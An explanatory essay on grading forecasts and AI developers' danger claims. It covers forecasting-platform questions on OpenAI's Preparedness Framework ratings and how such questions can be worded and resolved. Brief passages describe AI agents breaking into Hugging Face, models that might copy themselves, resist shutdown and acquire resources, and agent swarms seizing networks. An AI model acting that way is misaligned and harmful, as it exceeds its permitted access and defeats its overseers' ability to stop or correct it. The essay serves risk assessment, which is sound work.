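*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, is the clearest example of counting forecasts systematically, not just the memorable ones. Mandel and Barnes went through the reports that one group of Canadian intelligence analysts had written over about six years. They scored 1,514 forecasts that had a numerical probability and an outcome clear enough to judge. A list compiled from memory would make intelligence analysts look very inaccurate, because their agencies are known mainly for failures such as the false reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

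Mandel and Barnes measured *discrimination*, which is how well forecasters separate events that will happen from events that won't, and *calibration*, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given an 80% chance occur about 80% of the time. The analysts were very good at both. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder forecasts and those that mattered most for policy. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

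Barnes had managed the analysts, so he had an interest in a good result. The study's design limited his influence on that result, because the analysts had set their probabilities before the events and the study included both successes and failures. However, the study left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, which may have been worse than the others. A large set of routine forecasts will also contain many easy ones, so the high average doesn't show that the analysts would have foreseen a major surprise.

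Mandel and Barnes could detect underconfidence only because the unit attached numbers to its judgments, which developers seldom do in their danger claims.

ExxonMobil is a closer parallel because the dispute concerned what a company had said about the dangers of its own products. In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon had understood climate change for decades while casting doubt on it in public. The company accused the journalists of cherry-picking its documents and invited the public to read all of them and decide.

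Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard University accepted the invitation. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), they analyzed 187 documents: 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, 32 internal documents and 36 paid, editorial-style advertisements in *The New York Times*. They coded each document's position on whether climate change was real, caused by people, serious and solvable.

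| Kind of document | Accepted that climate change is real and caused by people |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertisements expressed doubt, and Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public. A critic could have alleged the same thing with a few quotations, but ExxonMobil could have answered by quoting some of its many papers that accepted the science. The percentages show that this acceptance was typical of its scientists' writing but not of its advertising.

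An ExxonMobil spokesman called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for and written it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports campaigns against the company, had helped pay for the research. In 2020 an ExxonMobil vice president published a more specific objection, that the study had compared Exxon's science with advertisements that were mostly Mobil's, although the two companies were separate until 1999. Supran and Oreskes replied with an analysis that separated the companies, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had each misled the public.

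That objection deserved an answer, and a registry will face similar ones about people who have changed companies. If each entry records the speaker's employer at the time of the claim, compilers can redo the analysis within hours.

In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf tested the company's private forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* compared all 16 available temperature projections that company scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with later measurements. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The projections were at least as good as those of independent scientists at the time. ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and cited a 2019 New York court ruling in its favor.

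Here too, the denominator included only the documents researchers could obtain. Journalists, archives and the company itself had made the internal documents public, and nobody outside ExxonMobil knows what else its files contain. AI developers have released far less internal material. A registry can compare their official statements with their employees' posts, but unless executives' private conversations also become public, it can't test Coxon's allegation that they admit more fear in private.

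The table shows how each compilation was built. "None stated" means that the compiler has not declared an interest in the result, but may still have one.

| Compilation | Source pool | Timing | Compiler's stake | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Words and actions of major AI companies | Retrospective | Campaigns for limits on AI | None |
| Keenable | Well-known people's failed predictions | Retrospective | None stated | None: 44 failures only |
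| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" predictions | Mixed | None stated | 12 chosen forecasts, 5 settled |
| AI Prophecy Index | Three forecasters | Mixed | None stated | 56 chosen predictions |
| jessicata | Predictions that Taylor came across | Mixed | Grades one of her own | 11 chosen predictions |
| Todd | His own forecasts, a panel and surveys | Forecasts made in advance, comparison chosen afterwards | Had argued that AI would advance quickly | Varies by question |
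| State of AI Report | All of its own yearly predictions | Prospective | Authors grade themselves | All 69 that were due |
| davegoldblatt | All 474 of Marcus's Substack posts | Retrospective | None stated | 2,218 claims found by language models |
| Armstrong and Sotala | Published AI predictions since the 1950s | Retrospective | Worked on AI risk | 95 dated predictions out of 257 |
| Arb Research | About a third of three writers' nonfiction | Retrospective | Client wanted to answer skeptics | Hundreds of predictions found in 475 files |
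| Luu | Wikipedia's futurists, plus others from memory | Retrospective | None stated | Predictions he could find and judge |
| Mandel and Barnes | One Canadian unit's intelligence reports | Probabilities set in advance, outcomes judged afterwards | Barnes had managed the unit | 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes |
| Supran and Oreskes, 2017 | ExxonMobil papers, internal documents and advertisements | Retrospective | Critics of the company, partly funded by its opponents | 187 documents |
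| Supran and colleagues, 2023 | All available ExxonMobil temperature projections | Projections made in advance, collected afterwards | The same | 16 projections |

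## Can forecasting-platform questions settle developers' claims?

Peter Diamandis and Dan Luu could grade the same predictions at 86% and 7% because nobody had fixed in advance what would count as success. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, whoever writes a question has to define what counts as "yes" before the forecasting starts. Metaculus users give probabilities for future events, and the site scores their accuracy. Manifold users bet play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability.

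A warning from OpenAI shows how a statement changes when it becomes a question. In early 2025 the company wrote in a system card that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" and that it expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quoted the passage while reviewing a set of open questions. One of them, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st...* (2024), covered much the same danger.

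| Part | OpenAI's warning | The Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Models can help novices make known biological threats | OpenAI reports a High score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk |
| Deadline | "In the near future" | December 31, 2025 |
| Resolution source | None | OpenAI |
| Probability | None | 40% in July 2025, from nine forecasters |

The question opened on December 4, 2024, before the result was known, so nobody can have written the test to suit it. Because the question has a deadline, compilers also don't have to decide when "the near future" ends. The 40% forecast records how likely outsiders thought the event was before it happened, which is the information compilers would find hardest to get elsewhere. A developer deserves more credit for a warning that outsiders doubted than for one that everybody already believed. But only nine people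 made forecasts, and the middle half of those forecasts ranged from 25% to 65%.

The change also had a drawback, because the question was about what OpenAI would report, while OpenAI's warning was about what models could do. If the company expected its models to reach the High level soon, it was partly predicting its own decision.

### The AI Digest survey

The Metaculus question was part of a larger project by AI Digest, a website that explains AI through demonstrations. AI Digest surveyed people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, and kept the answers of 421 of them. One topic was whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels by the end of 2025 than it had for o1-preview, a model from September 2024. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. The survey used the "pre-mitigation" ratings, which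 describe a model without its safeguards.

| Risk area | o1-preview's level | Level needed for "yes" | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The starting levels are those in OpenAI's system card for o1-preview, and Epoch AI gives the same ones in its review of the results. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, instead put CBRN at Low and cybersecurity at Medium in their introduction to the questions. This must be a mistake, because a model already at Medium for cybersecurity could not have exceeded its level by reaching Medium. The survey's background material also wrongly gave 35% as the best score so far on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, although a US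 government institute had already measured 45%. Forecasters expected 62% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 82%.

The participants weren't typical of the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and almost three-quarters had some experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Even this worried group put the probability for the CBRN question at only 30%.

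OpenAI settled two questions quickly by rating o3-mini Medium for autonomy and its Deep Research tool Medium for cybersecurity, both before it revised the framework in April 2025. The matching Metaculus question on autonomy, which had six forecasters, also resolved "yes". On persuasion, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance, far below the survey's 40%. This comparison is weak evidence of which group forecast better, because Metaculus users could change their forecasts after OpenAI stopped rating persuasion and the survey's participants could not.

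The *Brier score* is a common way to grade such forecasts. It squares the gap between each probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and takes the average. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the three settled questions, the survey's medians give:

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

The medians therefore did slightly worse than a constant 50%. But this result depends on how the organizers resolved the CBRN question, and that resolution is open to dispute. If they had also declared that question void, the score would have been 0.14, and if they had settled it as "no", 0.12.

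### The doubtful "yes" on biology

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to close the CBRN question as ambiguous because OpenAI's revised framework tracked the danger differently. Epoch AI's review, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, nevertheless lists the answer as "yes" because a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to have met the old standard.

The change of framework is the weaker objection to that answer. Under the old definition, a model was High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's revised framework kept only the second criterion for High, and calls people with basic training novices. It moved the expert criterion to Critical and put nuclear and radiological dangers on a separate research list. A model that meets the new definition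 would still seem to meet the second criterion of the old one.

The way OpenAI applied the new definition raises a stronger objection. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI decided to "treat" the model as High, while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters who doubted such help had been wrong. It may be right, and it also pointed to a separate study in which biologists and superforecasters had badly underestimated how much AI would help. But OpenAI's precaution is much better evidence of what the company decided than of what its model could do.

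The doubt remained a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, and that laboratory studies might yet change this. Astra passed three of the four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI gave it. One was a multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI counted every question the model had refused to answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it means that the pass depended on questions the model never answered.

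Question writers can prevent much of this trouble by listing the wordings that count. OpenAI has used at least three:

| OpenAI's wording | Where it used it | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | Astra, cybersecurity, August 7, 2026 | The model may have reached the level |
| "Treat as" | GPT-5, biology, August 2025 | OpenAI will apply the safeguards for that level |
| "Meets" | Astra, cybersecurity, September 1, 2026 | The model has reached the level |

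OpenAI made the two statements about Astra 25 days apart, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*. A question asking whether OpenAI would report a Critical model by the end of August would have resolved "yes" if "cannot rule out" counted, and "no" otherwise.

### When the developer is the judge

OpenAI has reasons to bias its ratings in either direction. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development, so a higher rating adds expense and delay. A higher rating is also a sign to customers that the product is powerful.

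Many of the survey's participants expected OpenAI to play dangers down. Their forecasts therefore mixed two beliefs, one about the technology and one about the company. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a model will reach the threshold. If one does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will report it. If none does, she still sees a 15% chance that OpenAI will apply the rating as a precaution. Her answer should be:

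(0.60 × 0.40) + (0.40 × 0.15) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

Her 30% matches the survey's median on CBRN, but it does not express doubt about the danger, since she thinks the dangerous capability is more likely than not to arrive. Epoch AI thinks participants mostly underestimated the models, though it suspects they also overrated OpenAI's motive to hold back.

In at least one case, OpenAI's verdict was more alarming than an outsider's test results. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra did succeed against such a target. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Because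 the Critical level requires attacks on well-protected systems, a question that relied on Irregular's tests might have resolved "no" when OpenAI's answer was "yes".

A developer can also meet a goal by defining it modestly. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own metrics, it had succeeded. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. This fits the definition, but a stricter judge might have required the system to work with less help.

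The obvious remedy is an independent resolution source. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, words many of them to be decided by a "resolution council", a group of people willing to study the evidence and make a judgment. Such a council could settle questions that can't be settled with published numbers. But it would need access to the models, often including versions without safeguards, and only the developer can provide that access. A question should therefore include a rule for what happens if the developer refuses.

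Compilers could also split the question in two, asking whether the council will find the capability and whether the developer will report it. If forecasters put the first at 60% and the second at 30%, the gap would show how far they expect the developer's reports to fall short of the council's findings.

### Risk levels and actual harm

Epoch AI describes half of the survey as dealing with real-world effects, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. But the survey measured those dangers only by OpenAI's ratings. Three "yes" answers therefore mean that OpenAI raised three ratings, whether or not anyone suffered an attack.

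Harm can also come before the rating that is supposed to warn of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not involved in the break-in. A registry that tracked only risk levels would have recorded Astra's rating in September as a major event but missed the break-in in July.

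Compilers can correct this by pairing each question about a capability with one about harm. For cybersecurity, the harm question might be whether an attack carried out mainly by AI will cause more than $1 billion in damage by a given date, with a named insurer or government agency as the source. Compilers should report the two results separately.

### What to do when a category disappears

OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed nearly everything the survey's risk questions depended on. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns and investigating misuse. It reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. It also divided model autonomy into three parts and kept only one, AI self-improvement, among the dangers it regularly measures.

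The cybersecurity and autonomy questions nearly went unanswered, as the persuasion question did. Both required a Medium rating, and OpenAI issued those ratings less than three months before it abolished the level. The first models OpenAI assessed under the new framework, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any category. If the earlier ratings had come a few months later, forecasters could have been right about the models and still received no answer.

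Persuasion had no obvious substitute source either. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that other developers' frameworks lacked the category. He objected to OpenAI's removal of it, found the company's reasons unconvincing, and thought it should at least have kept persuasion as a subject of research.

Compilers should publish the number of void questions alongside their totals. Three of the survey's four risk questions resolved "yes" and the fourth, on persuasion, was void, so the "yes" rate is 100% if compilers leave out persuasion and 75% if they count it. The difference could be important over many questions, because a developer might be more likely to drop a category when its models are close to a threshold. Nothing shows that OpenAI did this, but the number of void questions would let readers see how much dropped categories could affect the rate.

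Quoting a developer's definition in the question gives some protection if the developer later revises it. The options in Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* repeat OpenAI's 2023 definitions, including one for content as persuasive as that of a "country-wide change agent". Traders gave that option 19%. The market can still resolve after OpenAI's revision because it depends on which threshold a model reaches, whether or not OpenAI rates the model. But OpenAI no longer measures models against those definitions, so someone else would have to test them.

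The question should also name the document and version it relies on. OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Other developers also revise their categories, as Google DeepMind (2025) did when it added a new kind of capability level to its framework in April 2026.

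A fallback rule for persuasion might have taken two sentences. If OpenAI stopped rating the category, three named experts would apply the December 2023 definition to its most capable released model at the deadline. If they could not get enough evidence, the question would be void. Forecasters would have known the rule from the start, and the 40% forecast might have been checked against an outcome.

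### Forecasts that were two years late

On some Metaculus questions, people forecast a date, which avoids an arbitrary deadline. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the...* (2025), they forecast when OpenAI would report each level of AI self-improvement. The question opened in July 2025 and can stay open until 2041. OpenAI defines the High level as equivalent, compared with 2024, to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the Critical level as fully automated AI research.

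An early version of the Metaculus forecast, from 42 people, put High in April 2029. By October 2025, with 45 forecasters, the date had moved to December 2028. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). That was about 25 months before the revised forecast date.

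The rating came quickly. In July, none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached High for self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra found and fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, still below the score the company treats as a sign of High.

Metaculus has similar questions for OpenAI's other two categories. The table compares the forecasts of October 2025 with what OpenAI has since reported.

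| Level | Forecasters | Forecast date | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, High | 45 | December 2028 | November 2026 |
| Self-improvement, Critical | 45 | September 2031 | Not yet |
| Cybersecurity, High | 1 | April 2026 | March 2026 or earlier |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 1 | April 2027 | September 2026 |
| Biological and chemical, High | 1 | April 2026 | "Treated as" High since summer 2025 |
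| Biological and chemical, Critical | 1 | August 2027 | Not yet |

The March date for cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a High rating. Every level OpenAI has reached came sooner than forecast, but most of the forecast dates are still in the future, as in Todd's comparison.

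Rows with only one forecaster are weak evidence of outside opinion. The Metaculus dates for cybersecurity are one person's guesses. About two months after OpenAI began treating GPT-5 as High on biology, the only Metaculus forecaster on that question was still predicting a High rating for April 2026. That person may have stopped paying attention, or may have thought that a precaution didn't count. Compilers should publish the number of forecasters beside every probability and could set a minimum, such as 20, for using it.

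Copying a question to another platform can add ambiguities. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* refers readers to the Metaculus question for detailed criteria and offers a series of half-year deadlines. In December 2025, traders gave 20% for "Before H2 2026" and 31% for "Before H1 2027". Read literally, the first deadline expired at the end of June 2026, so a rating in November 2026 would fall under the second, at 31%. But traders also gave 16% for "Before H1 2026", which on the same reading left OpenAI only a few weeks. They may have meant the end of each half-year, which would put the November rating under the first deadline, at 20%. Writing "by December 31, 2026" would have removed the ambiguity.

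### "Replicate and survive in the wild"

In a 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Amodei said that AI models might become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" between 2025 and 2028. A Manifold user turned this into a question titled *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*. It would resolve "yes" if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had "sufficiently met this condition", and otherwise "no" on January 1, 2026.

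The question differs from Amodei's warning. Its deadline is the end of 2025, but his range runs to the end of 2028, so a "no" would leave three years of his forecast untested. The question also depends on an announcement, while he was talking about an ability. If an outside laboratory had shown a model copying itself between servers and evading every attempt to remove it, that alone would not have settled the question. Google DeepMind couldn't have settled it either, because it wasn't on the question's list.

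One trader wrote that the clause about Amodei's own claim was "the only reason I'm not betting it down to zero". That trader was betting on what Amodei might say, so the market price is a poor guide to how likely traders thought the capability was.

It's also unclear why a developer would make such an announcement. OpenAI puts autonomous replication on its research list, which has no High or Critical level for a model to reach. The company does define replication carefully, as a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, as well as committing illegal acts that add up to severe harm. A question writer could quote that definition, set the deadline at December 31, 2028 and let independent testers decide whether a model meets it.

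To catch most of these departures, someone who hasn't seen the question should read the original statement before the question opens and write down what would make the statement true or false. If the draft question could resolve "no" while the statement could still prove true, as it could here, the question writer should revise it or label it as a test of only part of the claim.

### Who decides what to ask?

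Platform users write and forecast questions that interest them. In October 2025, a Metaculus question about OpenAI's progress towards automating its own research had 45 forecasters, while a question about its progress towards models that could help people make biological weapons had one. A matching Metaculus question about Anthropic's levels for automated AI research had two forecasters in July 2025. A registry built from platform questions would therefore have a further selection bias towards topics that interest platform users.

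Ease of resolution also affects which claims become questions. AI Digest's four risk questions were all about OpenAI, which published a convenient scorecard. *Long list of AI questions* describes Metaculus as seeking explicit and rigorous questions and Manifold as having more of an "anything goes" attitude. A vague but serious warning may therefore end up on Manifold with loose criteria, or on neither site.

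Compilers can instead start from the registry. They could choose entries at random, try to write a question for each, and publish a list of the entries for which they couldn't write one. They could then put all the questions to the same panel. AI Digest's survey shows the advantage of this, because people who came for the questions on AI research also saw those on persuasion and biology. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

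Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of agents is a good candidate for such a question, since its deadline is still nine months away. A draft might look like this:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Original words | "Such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" |
| Question | By September 12, 2027, will a swarm of AI agents be able to seize most of a closed test network and hold it for a week, without human direction? |
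| Test network | At least 10,000 machines running ordinary, fully updated software, with a professional team defending them |
| Resolution source | Three security experts, named when the question opens, with no financial ties to a developer |
| If no developer gives access | The experts test the best publicly available models; a "no" then becomes "void" |
| If an expert withdraws | The other two choose a replacement |
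| Companion question | By the same date, will AI agents acting without human direction cause more than $1 billion in damage? |

Nobody could run the test on the real internet, so the draft replaces "the entire internet" with "most of a model internet". Amodei might object that 10,000 machines are too few, or that his swarm would not face such an alert team of defenders. Compilers should send him the draft and invite those objections before the question opens. Even if he never replies, readers can compare his words with the test, and forecasters will know what they are predicting.
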